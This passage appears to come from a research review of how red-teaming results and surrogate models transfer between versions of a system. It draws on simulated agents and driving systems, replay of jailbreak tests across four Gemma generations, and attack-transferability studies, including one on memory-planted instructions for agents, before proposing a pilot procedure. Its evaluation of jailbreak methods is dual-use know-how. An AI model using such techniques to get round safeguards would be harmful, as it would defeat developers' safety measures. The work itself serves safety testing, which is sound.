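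For comparable systems, Corso and Kochenderfer added a transformation before and after each old solution. If the old car had a blind spot on its left and the new one has the same blind spot on its right, the old solution sends the pedestrian in from the wrong side. It works again if the method mirrors the situation before applying the old solution and then mirrors the recommended movement. The method learns these transformations along with the weights, starting from one that changes almost nothing.

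They tested all this in four settings:

- **Improving agent in a gridworld.** An agent crosses a small grid of squares while an adversary tries to collide with it. The systems under test were ten checkpoints from one training run.
- **Different gridworlds.** Each system was the best agent for a grid with its own walls and rewards.
- **Improving car.** A car with simple driving rules had a blind spot that always faced the same way and narrowed from 30° to 6° over ten versions.
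- **Different cars.** Nine cars had blind spots of various widths and directions, and the researchers chose them to be as dissimilar as possible.

The main measure was how many training steps the adversary needed to come close to the best result of a search from scratch. On the improving systems, the method without transformations cut this number by up to 50% in the gridworld and by more than a factor of ten for some versions of the car. In the different gridworlds, it needed more steps than a search from scratch without the transformations, but up to 50% fewer with them.

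The simplest form of reuse was fine-tuning, which retrained only the last layer of the previous adversary's network. This gave the search a head start, but in three of the four settings it ended up worse than starting from scratch. The researchers suggest that the features learned for one system were not useful for the next, and that retraining the last layer alone couldn't make up for this. Retraining the whole network might have done better, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning fails in general.

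The head start shrank across a series of improving systems as failures became rarer, but it tended to grow across a series of comparable systems, probably because a larger collection of old solutions is more likely to include a close match. A red team with only two or three old versions would see little of that growth. Each search also had a budget of three million training steps, far more than in red-teaming.

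### Later tests in simulated driving and robotics

Replay did much better in a later comparison. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested agents that parked a car, kept a humanoid walking or drove along a road. They compared the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues with replay and with a genetic search. The genetic search mutates and recombines old failures and uses a surrogate to pick the most promising results. The table gives the average number of failures found, with 100 tests for each search.

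| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling with a failure predictor | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Replay of training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |
| Genetic search from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

On the humanoid, where Uesato and colleagues had seen their largest gain, the predictor still found significantly more failures than random testing, but the difference was too small to show in whole-number averages. One likely reason is the smaller amount of data, since this agent had trained for only about 7,000 episodes, while Uesato and colleagues used 200,000. In the driving tests, the genetic search found 42 failures, but that number overstates what it achieved because most of them involved similar behaviour. A different search, which improved one old failure at a time, found 11 failures that were much more varied.

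Biagiola and Tonella then trained new agents in easier environments, so that the recorded failures would be of little use. Replaying those failures found 1 failure in parking, 1 on the humanoid and 2 in driving. A search guided by a surrogate with graded scores, such as how close the robot came to falling, found 3, 12 and 10 respectively. With pass/fail scores, the search found 3 in each. Near-misses were therefore informative even when replaying old failures found almost no new ones.

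The training records in such studies come from many versions of an agent, so they are partly out of date for the final one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, measured by how much. They took training records for the same three tasks and reran most of the recorded inputs on the final agent. Few of the pass/fail labels changed, but most of the labels were passes. Their counts also show roughly what happened to the failures:

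| Task | Labels that changed | Old failures that now pass | Current failures that used to pass | Pass/fail correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2.0% | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 7.9% | 59% | 57% | 0.4 |
| Driving | 10.0% | 38% | 44% | 0.5 |

On the humanoid, more than half of the current failures were on inputs that an earlier checkpoint had passed, so replaying every recorded failure would have missed them. In parking, about 40% of the recorded failures still failed, compared with 1.4% of all inputs, so the old failures were still a good place to start testing. Some of the changes between pass and fail are noise, because the researchers ran each input once and an agent can pass and fail the same test on different tries.

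Xu and colleagues also came close to testing whether a GP fitted to earlier versions of an agent can find failures in a new one. They fitted GPs, which they called Kriging models, to the training records and used them to rank 3,000 new inputs without querying the final agent. The 50 inputs ranked highest by an ensemble of ten GPs included an average of 1.3 new failures in parking, 7.6 on the humanoid and 6.7 in driving. Random testing found less than one in parking and driving and at most four on the humanoid. The training records therefore helped, although not much in parking.

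The surrogate that Xu and colleagues designed did better, with 6.6, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures from the same kind of ranking. It learns from the record of each step in an episode and simulates how a new test would unfold, whereas the GPs used only the starting conditions and the result. A red team that keeps full transcripts of its agent runs, not just their scores, would at least have the data to try something similar.

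They counted only failures that were not already in the records. In driving, a genetic search with their surrogate found about 37 failures in 50 tests, but 33 of these were exact copies of known ones. A raw count would have made it look like the best method, even though it found fewer than four new failures.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has tested transfer between more dissimilar systems. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) replayed recorded traffic in simulation with several experimental driving programs. They trained a network to predict collisions and near-misses from an embedding of each ten-second recording. They then applied the network, without retraining it, to a substantially different program that had learned by imitating recorded drives. The new program collided more often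 as the predicted difficulty rose, and it also left the road or its route more often in difficult recordings.

This study's inputs are the closest of the group to those in red-teaming, since the predictor worked on embeddings of complex scenes. The predictor also learned from several programs, which should make it less likely to pick up the quirks of any one of them. However, in about half of the recordings only Waymo's own car was moving. A predictor could get much of the ranking right by separating empty roads from busy ones, without learning how earlier programs failed. The study didn't compare its predictor with a simple rule of that kind.

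### Why these settings favour transfer

Checkpoints from one training run share a design, a goal and most of their training experience, while two releases of a language model may differ in all three. The developer may also have trained the newer release specifically on the failures that red-teamers found. Xu and colleagues' reruns show that many of the situations that cause failures can change even between checkpoints.

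The improving car is an even easier case. Its blind spot narrows without changing direction, so everything hidden from the new version was also hidden from the old one. This resembles the hypothetical update with 45 repairs and no new failures. A search that concentrates on old weak spots is unlikely to go wrong in this setting, which produced the more than tenfold saving. In the different gridworlds, where failures could appear in new places, the same method was slower than using no transfer.

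The inputs were also simple. Uesato and colleagues described each track with 12 numbers, and Biagiola and Tonella described each test with 24 to 47. An old red-teaming campaign covers far less of the space of sentence embeddings than these tests covered of their input spaces. The simulators also recorded crashes and falls directly, so a change of judge could not be mistaken for a change in the agent.

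Data were also far more plentiful than in most red-teaming. Tests on physical robots have budgets closer to a red team's. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) allows 100 trials and compares six combinations of surrogate and acquisition function for choosing the camera angle, table height and object position. But it evaluates one robot policy at a time, so it doesn't test whether results carry over to the next version.

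*Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of how developers retest robot software after a change, notes a lack of systematic research on the subject. It also argues that the usual shortcut for ordinary software, which relies on changes having only local effects, doesn't work for autonomous systems.

### What carries over to a multitask GP

Several of the ideas carry over, though the sizes of the savings don't. If an update cuts every input's chance of failure by the same factor, the logarithm of that chance falls by the same amount for every input. A GP fitted to the logarithm can represent this as a lower mean for the new version and keep $\rho$ at 1. On the original scale, the update would also shrink the differences between inputs, so each version would need its own mean and variance.

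Importance weighting works with any surrogate but only with some acquisition functions. Expected improvement always picks the candidate with the highest value, so there is no probability $q(x)$ to divide by. Testers who want a failure rate as well as a list of failures have to draw at least some of their queries at random, using the GP's predicted chance of failure to set the probabilities.

The attention weights serve the same purpose as a correlation that varies between inputs, and the fresh solution resembles the difference function $d$ that lets a GP depart from the old scores. Corso and Kochenderfer could learn weights for every situation because they had millions of steps, whereas a campaign of 100 agent runs might be enough to learn a difference function at most. Their transformations would be even harder to reuse, because although a GP could compare a new input with a transformed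 version of an old one, prompts have no obvious equivalent of a mirror image.

*Bug2Scenario* (2026), a method for testing driving systems, turns a known failure into a family of controlled variants with the same root cause. After an update, engineers can rerun the variants to see whether the weakness persists, lessens or disappears. A red team might learn about $d$ more directly by using a similar family of prompts to set its length-scale.

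*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) searches for scenarios where two versions of a system respond differently to the same change, such as worse visibility. These are, in effect, the scenarios where $d$ is largest. Comparing the versions on a new scenario requires running both, but a red team that picks prompts from its old record already has the old version's scores and needs to query only the new version.

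## What replaying old tests shows across generations of language models

Running old tests on a new model is the most direct way to find out whether two versions fail on the same inputs. Several teams have done this with language models, but few recorded enough detail to estimate how strongly the versions' failures correlate. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) gives the fullest comparison, covering four generations of Gemma, a family of open models that Google released between 2024 and 2026.

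### Replay across four generations of Gemma

Mitra ran three automated searches against each generation, changing only the random seed between searches. Each search started from HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, and ran for 200 rounds of 50 tests. For each category of harm, it filled a grid of 36 cells, keeping the highest-scoring test of each type. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged every answer. A test counted as causing a failure only if the tested model didn't refuse and its answer contained harmful content.

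By this measure, 21.3% of the saved tests caused a failure on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Mitra then replayed each set of saved tests on the other three generations, where only 1.4% to 7.9% caused a failure.

Replay was often no better than using the original list of requests without any search. The unmodified requests caused failures 5.2% of the time on Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, 11.3% on Gemma 3 and 4.6% on Gemma 4. Tests saved from other generations caused failures 4.5–6.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 1.4–2.8% on Gemma 4, so the original list worked better on both. On Gemma 1 the rate for saved tests was 4.7–7.9%, which is slightly better at most, and those tests all came from newer models.

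However, these rates cover every saved test, including the many that never broke the model they came from. A red team would probably replay only the known failures, and Mitra's figures give an upper bound on how many of those would work again. About a third of the tests saved from Gemma 3 had caused a failure there, and 2.4% of the whole set caused one on Gemma 4. Even if that 2.4% came entirely from the known failures, at most about 7% of them still worked on Gemma 4, not much more than the 4.6% for unmodified requests. The same calculation for tests from Gemma 2 on Gemma 3 gives an upper bound of about 35%, three times the rate for unmodified requests, so replaying only the known failures might have been worthwhile for that update.

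A replay took about eight minutes and a search about four hours, mostly because a replay sends only about 250 tests and a search sends 10,000. On Gemma 4, the search filled about 30 cells of the grid with failures, while replaying Gemma 3's tests found about six failures. Replay found more failures per minute, but it would have been a poor substitute for the search because, as in the earlier 1,000-input example, most of the current failures weren't on the old list.

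Tests from different generations also tended to cause failures in different cells. Mitra compared the three sets replayed on Gemma 3 and found that, for any two sets, only 20–35% of the cells where either caused failures were cells where both did. A team that replays several old campaigns should therefore find more failures than one that replays only the latest.

### How the scoring rule changed the result

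The first version of Mitra's paper reported much higher failure rates because it counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even a harmless generality. The November 2026 version corrects this and reports both measures. Counting all non-refusals had inflated the failure rate by a factor of two to three on the model that the search had attacked, and six to sixteen on the other generations.

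The error was larger for replayed tests, so it also made the generations look more alike. Under the old rule, tests developed against other generations worked on Gemma 3 about 45% of the time, compared with 69% for tests developed against Gemma 3 itself, so the replayed tests seemed about two-thirds as effective. Under the new rule, they are a fifth as effective or less. Copyright had looked like a permanent weakness because tests for it succeeded 100% of the time in all four generations. The corrected rates are between 16% and 34%.

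A surrogate fitted to the old scores would have learned which prompts get an answer. That does seem to carry over between generations, so testers would have estimated a high $\rho$ for something they weren't looking for. Graded scores can cause a milder version of the same problem. Mitra's judge gave relevant but harmless answers 0.3 out of 1, so a GP fitted to that scale would partly predict willingness to answer.

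Refusals are much easier to judge than harm. Mitra had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, check 52 of the saved answers, and the two judges agreed about refusals 96% of the time. Of the 46 answers that the smaller judge had labelled harmful, the larger one confirmed 34, including 18 of 21 on cybercrime but only 5 of 10 on copyright. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.15 for harm. That figure probably understates how well the judges agreed. Mitra picked the answers for their high scores, so nearly all of them had the same label, and *AdversaBench* (2026) shows that kappa can be close to zero in such samples even when two judges mostly agree.

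The judge's mistakes matter more in this design than they would in a random sample, because a search that keeps the highest score in each cell tends to keep answers that the judge scored too generously. The replay did not select for high scores on the new model. Some of the drop in scores from the search to the replay therefore comes from the judge's overly generous scores in the search, but Mitra's data don't show how much.

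Keeping the same judge for both versions helps, but the result can still depend on how strict the judge is. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco kept the verdicts of all five judges. If two votes were enough to confirm a failure, Opus 4.8 failed slightly more often than Fable 5.1 (9.91% against 9.75%). With the four votes Franco required, Opus 4.8 failed less often (5.76% against 8.19%).

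### Whether the same categories stay weak

Categories of harm were steadier than individual tests. The table gives Mitra's failure rates by category, averaged over the searches on each generation.

| Category | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
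| Harassment | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| General harm | 26.4% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Illegal activity | 9.3% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Mitra doesn't report correlations between these columns, but they can be calculated from the table. Between neighbouring generations, they are about 0.73, 0.59 and 0.51. Two generations apart, they are 0.56 (Gemma 1 and 3) and 0.14 (Gemma 2 and 4), and between Gemma 1 and Gemma 4 the correlation is −0.27. This looks a lot like the discounting by age described earlier. A correlation of 0.6 per update would fall to 0.36 after two updates and 0.22 after three.

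Seven categories are far too few to confirm that pattern. A correlation of 0.59 from seven points has a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.9. Each of the three neighbouring correlations also depends heavily on one category. Without cybercrime, the first two fall to 0.16 and 0.20, and without misinformation, the third falls to −0.11. The rates can also vary widely between searches of the same model. The three searches on Gemma 2 found cybercrime rates of 11%, 81% and 50%, and one search on Gemma 4 found a copyright rate of 69% where the other two found 3%. So not every difference between generations is due to the update.

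Franco's results allow the same calculation with ten categories and thousands of attempts per model. For tree search, the correlation is 0.43 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, 0.56 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and −0.08 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. For the single persuasive rewording, the correlations are −0.14, 0.67 and 0.11 in the same order, but that attack succeeded only 33 times against Fable 5. Like Mitra's results, the tree-search figures show some similarity between neighbouring versions and little or none between those two versions apart.

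Even neighbouring versions had different weak spots when Franco divided the ten categories into 55 subcategories and pooled the results of the two attacks. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware (26.7%), Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%) and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation (45.6%).

Broad patterns may therefore survive an update that makes most of the individual tests useless. Cybercrime was the weakest category for both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, yet no set of old tests made Gemma 3 fail more than 6.7% of the time. This is mildly encouraging for surrogates, which can learn that a whole topic is weak, while replay can only repeat particular wordings. To represent a weakness that broad, a GP would need a long length-scale or a separate mean for each category. But testers who know the weak category still have to search within it, since the rates in the table are what Mitra found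 after thousands of tests. That knowledge can also go out of date in one release. Testers using a surrogate from Gemma 3 to test Gemma 4 would have searched cybercrime, where the failure rate had fallen from 83% to 2%, as well as misinformation, where it was still 53%.

These were also very large updates. The models grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images. A routine update to a deployed model might well preserve more of its failures. All four models belong to one family, and with only three searches per model, no difference between two generations can reach statistical significance, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. The first version of the paper reported values near 0.03 due to a programming error.

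### Other measurements between versions

Sheng and Lu's results for smaller updates allow a rough check, although they concern wrong answers rather than harmful ones. Sheng and Lu compared Llama 3 with a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which Meta released three months later. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but 29% of the right answers became wrong, and nearly as many answers changed from wrong to right. From their counts, the pass/fail correlation between the two versions is about 0.59, and about 13% of Llama 3.1's mistakes were on questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly.

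School mathematics is closer to red-teaming because the models made few mistakes on it. When Alibaba replaced Qwen2 with Qwen2.5, only 4% of the correct answers became wrong. But the update fixed so many old mistakes that the new ones made up about 37% of Qwen2.5's total, and a tester who replayed only Qwen2's mistakes would have missed them. The correlation was only about 0.37. Some updates changed far more answers. Between two minor versions of Mistral's 7B model, 55% of the correct answers to harder mathematics problems became wrong, while overall accuracy rose slightly.

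*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance rates varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between families, even over several generations. Stable averages like these are weak evidence that the same inputs still fail, because responses to individual inputs can change a lot while the average stays similar, as the Llama 3.1 example shows.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* gives some evidence about harmful answers, but it reports two sets of failure rates for the older models. The main text puts Claude Sonnet 3.5's rate under 3%, and the earlier estimate that at least five in six of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures were new used that figure. An appendix table gives 9% for Sonnet 3.5 and 19% for Sonnet 4.5, which lowers the minimum share of new failures to about half. For GPT-5, the minimum falls from three-quarters to about 30%. The table is the safer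 source because it matches the changes between generations that the study reports. GPT-5's rise came entirely from prompts with images, where the failure rate went from 9% to 27%. On text the rate fell from 30% to 26%, and a single correlation would not show this difference between images and text either.

For other behaviours, *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested whether three releases of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model met a list of requirements. Most updates left the results stable or improved them, but 22.9% of cases got worse. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't mention. This is a concern for red-teamers, who often look for failures that nobody thought to rule out.

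There is less evidence on agents. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested whether agents carry out malicious instructions planted in their memory, and found that the failure rates of successive OpenAI models didn't follow their release order. In one test, removing a tool the agent had never used changed what the agent did. Testers who replay an old agent run therefore have to reproduce its tools and settings exactly, or they will mistake the effects of a changed environment for a difference between models. By contrast, *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little adaptation, but it didn't measure how often.

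These comparisons need a baseline for how much an unchanged model's results vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to one model, Llama 3.1 8B, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). For 32% of the prompts, the verdict changed at least once. If a prompt causes a failure half the time, replaying it once on the same model will make the failure seem fixed half the time. Mitra avoided most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero, and Sheng and Lu also used deterministic answers. A red team testing a commercial service may not be able to do the same, but if the old version is still available, the team can replay some old tests on it and subtract the change it sees there.

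### What predicts transfer between two models

If some pairs of models share more failures than others, a red team might be able to tell in advance whether an old campaign will be useful. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families (380 ordered pairs). They sent the same 10,329 test inputs to every model and collected ten answers to each. They then measured how well an input's average score on one model predicted whether at least one of the ten answers from another model was clearly harmful.

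The prediction was better when the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. To measure this similarity, Angell and colleagues recorded each model's internal activations for 10,000 ordinary instructions. For every instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations and counted how many of these neighbours the two models had in common. Very similar models always shared many failures. Less similar models only sometimes did, although the relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

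They also checked whether similarity between models makes failures carry over. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless instructions. The two models became more similar internally, and failures found on the imitating model then carried over to the other more often.

A developer could measure the similarity between two versions before sending any harmful prompts and use it as a first guess at $\rho$. An outside team would need access to the model's activations to do this. The guess could be too high after a safety update, because similarity measured only on harmless prompts may not reflect a fix that changes only the answers to harmful ones.

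Inputs that worked reliably over ten answers from the old model were also better candidates for transfer than those that worked once. A single answer is a poor measure of an input's strength, because for nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from the lowest possible value to the highest. This may partly explain why Mitra saw so little transfer. Mitra's search optimised each test against one model and scored one answer, so it could keep tests that only just worked. Angell and colleagues instead used a fixed collection not tuned to the models in the study. They also warn that weak judges exaggerate transfer by counting non-refusals as failures, the error that Mitra later corrected.

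Some shared components also seem to help attacks transfer between models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tuned text inputs against pairs of models that read both text and images, then tried them on 14 others. A single input's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% between models, and seemed higher on models with the same underlying language model. A shared image component made little or no difference. Inputs that exist only as numbers inside one model, not as text, mostly failed on other models.

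It isn't clear that belonging to the same family in itself does much to make models' errors more similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or architecture, or if they were more accurate. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. The errors of any two models had a correlation of about 0.65 after the study limited the influence of extreme cases.

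A correlation like that may arise mostly because some questions are hard for every model. In red-teaming, part of $\rho$ would then be unrelated to what the new version inherited from the old one, and a different developer's model, tested on the same inputs, might be almost as good a source. *AdversaBench* offers some support for this, since prompts it generated against a model with 8 billion parameters also worked on a much stronger one with 70 billion.

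The breadth of the old campaign also matters, at least after the model has been fine-tuned on the failures found. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) fine-tuned a model on failures found by an existing search method, and its own method still succeeded 22.53% of the time. When the model was instead fine-tuned on failures found by the new method, the existing method succeeded 0.03% of the time. Yun and colleagues found nearly the same asymmetry with a different search method, so it is probably not specific to one experiment.

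### Whether anyone has tested a transferred surrogate

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have fitted a multitask surrogate to one version of a language model, used it to red-team the next version and counted the queries this saved. The simpler question of whether failures found on one model predict failures on others is also open, and *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as future work.

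*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) comes closest to reusing a surrogate on a different language model. It describes a policy that learns from past results which kinds of test prompt to generate next, much as a surrogate and an acquisition function do together. The researchers trained two variants against one model and then used them on another without further training. Moved from Llama-3 to Mistral, the more cautious variant succeeded 31.2% of the time, compared with 36.3% for one trained on Mistral directly. The more aggressive variant lost less, succeeding 55.5% of the time in the transfer test compared with 56.7% for direct training. Both did better than WildTeaming, an earlier method that doesn't learn in this way.

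These strong results contrast sharply with Mitra's. One likely reason is that the policy carries over a preference for certain kinds of prompt, while replay reuses the prompts themselves. If so, this is further evidence that general patterns last longer than individual tests. But Llama-3 and Mistral come from different developers, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to an updated model trained to resist the first campaign's findings. It also measured the success rate of a fixed policy without letting it learn on the new model, so it doesn't show whether starting with the old policy would still help after a few hundred queries.

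*ProEval*, described earlier, transferred a GP between language models, but it searched for wrong answers rather than harmful ones and didn't estimate the correlation between successive versions of a model.

The missing experiment would not need much computing. Mitra's twelve searches, including all the replays and checks, took about 60 hours of computing. Someone who kept all 10,000 scores from a search on Gemma 2, not just the best test in each cell, could fit a multitask GP to them and compare it on Gemma 3 with three baselines: a GP that starts with no data, a replay of the known failures, and the unmodified list of requests. In Mitra's data the unmodified list often outperformed replay, so it is the baseline most likely to beat the surrogate.

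## A procedure for deciding whether to reuse the old surrogate

Nobody has published a tested procedure for deciding when to reuse a red-teaming surrogate. Even for ordinary Bayesian optimization, Hvarfner and colleagues describe deciding when not to transfer as an open problem. The procedure here is therefore a proposal, based on results from tuning tasks, simulated robots and replayed prompts. Its thresholds are judgement calls, and a team should set its own before it sees any scores from the new version.

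### Put the old scores on the new scale

The team first chooses the judge for the new campaign and uses it to rescore the old answers, which requires no queries. A team that kept its chat transcripts can rescore everything, since at about $0.014 per judgement, rescoring all 20,000 answers from a campaign as large as Lee and colleagues' would cost about $280. People should still check a sample of perhaps 100 answers, half of them judged to be failures, because a judge can make the same mistake on both versions.

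Developers sometimes change how they score their models. The safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from improved evaluations and are not directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini cards.

Developers also change what they allow. Claude Opus 5 has the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic now lets the model look for vulnerabilities in source code at all access levels. An answer that counted as a failure on Fable 5 may therefore be acceptable on Opus 5, and a surrogate fitted to the old labels would direct queries toward behaviour that the developer permits. The team should relabel the old answers under the new policy before comparing the two versions.

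### Run a pilot on the new version

A pilot of 100 queries could consist of 25 old failures, 25 old passes and 50 random inputs that the old campaign never tested. The first 50 are co-located queries, which give the most precise evidence about the task correlation $\rho$. The untested inputs show whether the old surrogate predicts accurately where it had little data, and they can serve as the random queries that a new campaign would start with anyway. If the old version is still available, the team can also run the untested inputs on it to get 50 more pairs of scores.

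The team should draw the old failures at random from every category of harm instead of taking the worst ones. If the developer says which failures it used in safety training, the sample should include both used and unused ones. Otherwise the pilot may test only the failures that the developer fixed most thoroughly.

Samples this small give rough answers. In the earlier 1,000-input example with 45 repairs and 20 new failures, one in ten old failures still fails. A sample of 25 old failures would all pass about 2.5% of the time. A sample of 25 old passes would include a new failure 42% of the time, and 50 random inputs from the pool would include at least one current failure 73% of the time. A pilot can show whether the old failures are a reasonable place to start, but it can't show where the new ones are.

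The team then checks whether the two versions rank the inputs in the same order. One measure is Kendall's tau, the share of input pairs that both versions put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If scores are normally distributed and free of noise, a $\rho$ of 0.9 corresponds to a tau of 0.71, and a $\rho$ of 0.5 to a tau of 0.33.

The team should calculate tau once for all 50 co-located queries and once for the 25 old failures. With 25 inputs, tau between two unrelated versions would have a standard deviation of 0.14, so any value below about 0.28 could be due to chance. The value for all 50 queries will probably overestimate tau for the pool, because half the sample consists of old failures, which are easy to rank apart from passes.

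Besides rank agreement, the team should check that old failures cause the new version to fail more often than random inputs do, because an update can preserve the order and still push every old failure below the threshold. If the team can run a few more queries, it should also compare the old failures with a plain list of harmful requests, which worked better than replayed tests on two of the four models in Mitra's study.

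### Choose what to reuse

| Pilot result | What to reuse |
|---|---|
| The versions agree overall and among the old failures, which still fail more often than random inputs | Old scores and kernel settings (full transfer) |
| Agreement is weak or breaks down among the old failures, but the old kernel settings predict held-out pilot scores better than standard settings do | Kernel settings only |
| The old kernel settings predict no better than standard ones | Nothing except the input pool (fresh start) |

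The second row applies when an update makes the old version's worst region the safest. A team could instead keep the old scores and fit the difference function $d$ described earlier, but resending 25 old failures gives little evidence of how far a repair spreads. Inputs that the old version couldn't accept, such as images or calls to a new tool, need a fresh start regardless of the pilot's results.

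### Keep checking during the campaign

Even after a good pilot, the team should reserve part of its query budget for a search that ignores the old data. If that search gets a share $r$ of the queries, the team needs at most $1/r$ times as many queries to reach any given result as it would using that search alone. The worst case is a factor of two with half the budget, as in the safeguard from the tests on simulated agents, and a factor of four with a quarter. A team might begin with half and drop to a quarter once the old surrogate has predicted a few dozen new scores well.

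To decide whether to drop the source, the team can fit two surrogates, one with the old scores and one without, and have both predict each new score before the answer comes in. A running total compares them:

$$D_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log p_{\text{with}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{without}}(y_i)\big].$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}(y_i)$ and $p_{\text{without}}(y_i)$ are the probability densities that the two surrogates assigned to the score $y_i$ before it was observed. The comparison takes computing time but no extra queries. When $D_n$ reaches −3, the new scores are about 20 times as probable under the surrogate built without the old data, and the team drops the source.

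The rule needs a limit on how much any single query can change $D_n$. In the running example, input A scored 0.3 on the old version. At $\rho=0.9$, a multitask GP predicts 0.22 for A on the new version, with a standard deviation of 0.17, while a target-only GP predicts −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If A then scores −0.7, $D_n$ drops by 13, so one repaired input would be enough to discard a source that may be accurate for every other input. If each query can change $D_n$ by at most 1, the team needs at least three bad predictions before it drops the source. In a large campaign, the team could keep a separate total for each category of harm.

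The total should include both the reserved queries and those chosen using the old surrogate. A search guided by the old surrogate will expose inputs that the surrogate wrongly predicted would fail, but will rarely test inputs that it predicted would pass.

### When the pilot is worth its cost

Suppose a fresh search needs 1,000 queries to find as many failures as the team wants. Reusing the old surrogate saves 600 queries if the transfer works and wastes 300 if it doesn't, and the pilot costs 100. (These numbers are invented.) If the transfer has a probability $p$ of working, the average saving is

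$$600p - 300(1-p) - 100 = 900p - 400,$$

which is positive when $p$ is above about 44%.

The threshold falls when pilot queries also serve as target data. If a campaign would start with 50 random queries anyway, half of the pilot replaces them, so the pilot adds 50 queries and the threshold is 39%. If every pilot query replaces an equally useful one, the pilot adds no queries and the threshold is 33%.

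This calculation assumes that the team goes ahead with the transfer whatever the pilot shows, in which case there is little point in running one. A pilot is valuable because it can prevent bad transfers. Suppose it approves 80% of the transfers that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't. With a net cost of $c$ queries, the average saving is then

$$0.8\times 600p - 0.2\times 300(1-p) - c = 540p - 60 - c.$$

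| Net cost of the pilot | Break-even if the team always transfers | Break-even if the team follows the pilot | Transferring without a pilot is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 44% | 30% | 39% |
| 50 queries | 39% | 20% | 53% |
| 0 queries | 33% | 11% | 67% |

If all the pilot queries are extra, the pilot is the best option only when $p$ is between 30% and 39%. Below that range, a fresh start is better, and above it, the team saves more on average by transferring straight away. If the team would have made all the pilot queries anyway, the range widens to between 11% and 67%. Most of the pilot queries should therefore be ones the team would have made anyway.

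The reserved search also reduces how many queries reuse can save or waste. If both searches find failures at a steady rate and don't find the same ones, splitting the queries equally between them reduces the possible saving from 600 queries to about 430, and the possible waste from 300 to about 130.

Nobody has measured $p$ for successive versions of a language model, and the pilot's accuracy of 80% is also a guess. The percentages in the table stay the same if every quantity shrinks by a factor of ten, but a pilot of ten queries would be much less accurate. With a true $\rho$ of 0.5, the standard error from ten pairs is at least 0.21. A team with only 100 agent runs may do better to skip the separate pilot and split its runs between the two searches from the start.

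### What it means when a search finds little

If 100 queries chosen with the old surrogate cause no failures, the new version may be safer, or the search may have missed the inputs that now cause failures. For example, suppose two possible new versions both fail on 1% of inputs in the old weak spots, but the first fails on 0.1% of other inputs and the second on 2%. A search of 100 queries in the old weak spots would find no failures 37% of the time on either version, so an empty result doesn't help distinguish them. But 100 random queries outside the weak spots would find no failures 90% of the time on the first version and only 13% of the time on the second.

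So if the old surrogate finds few failures, that result cannot support a claim of safety by itself. If the reserved search does find failures, the old surrogate directed the search to the wrong inputs. If the reserved search also finds few, it is more plausible that the new version is safer, but the number of queries limits how much the team can conclude. After 100 random queries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence, which would mean 30,000 failing inputs in a pool of a million.

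Uesato and colleagues illustrate the limit with a carmaker that considers one at-fault accident worse than losing the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The carmaker would need to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident its car was worth deploying. They also point out that random testing can create a false sense of safety by missing every failure.

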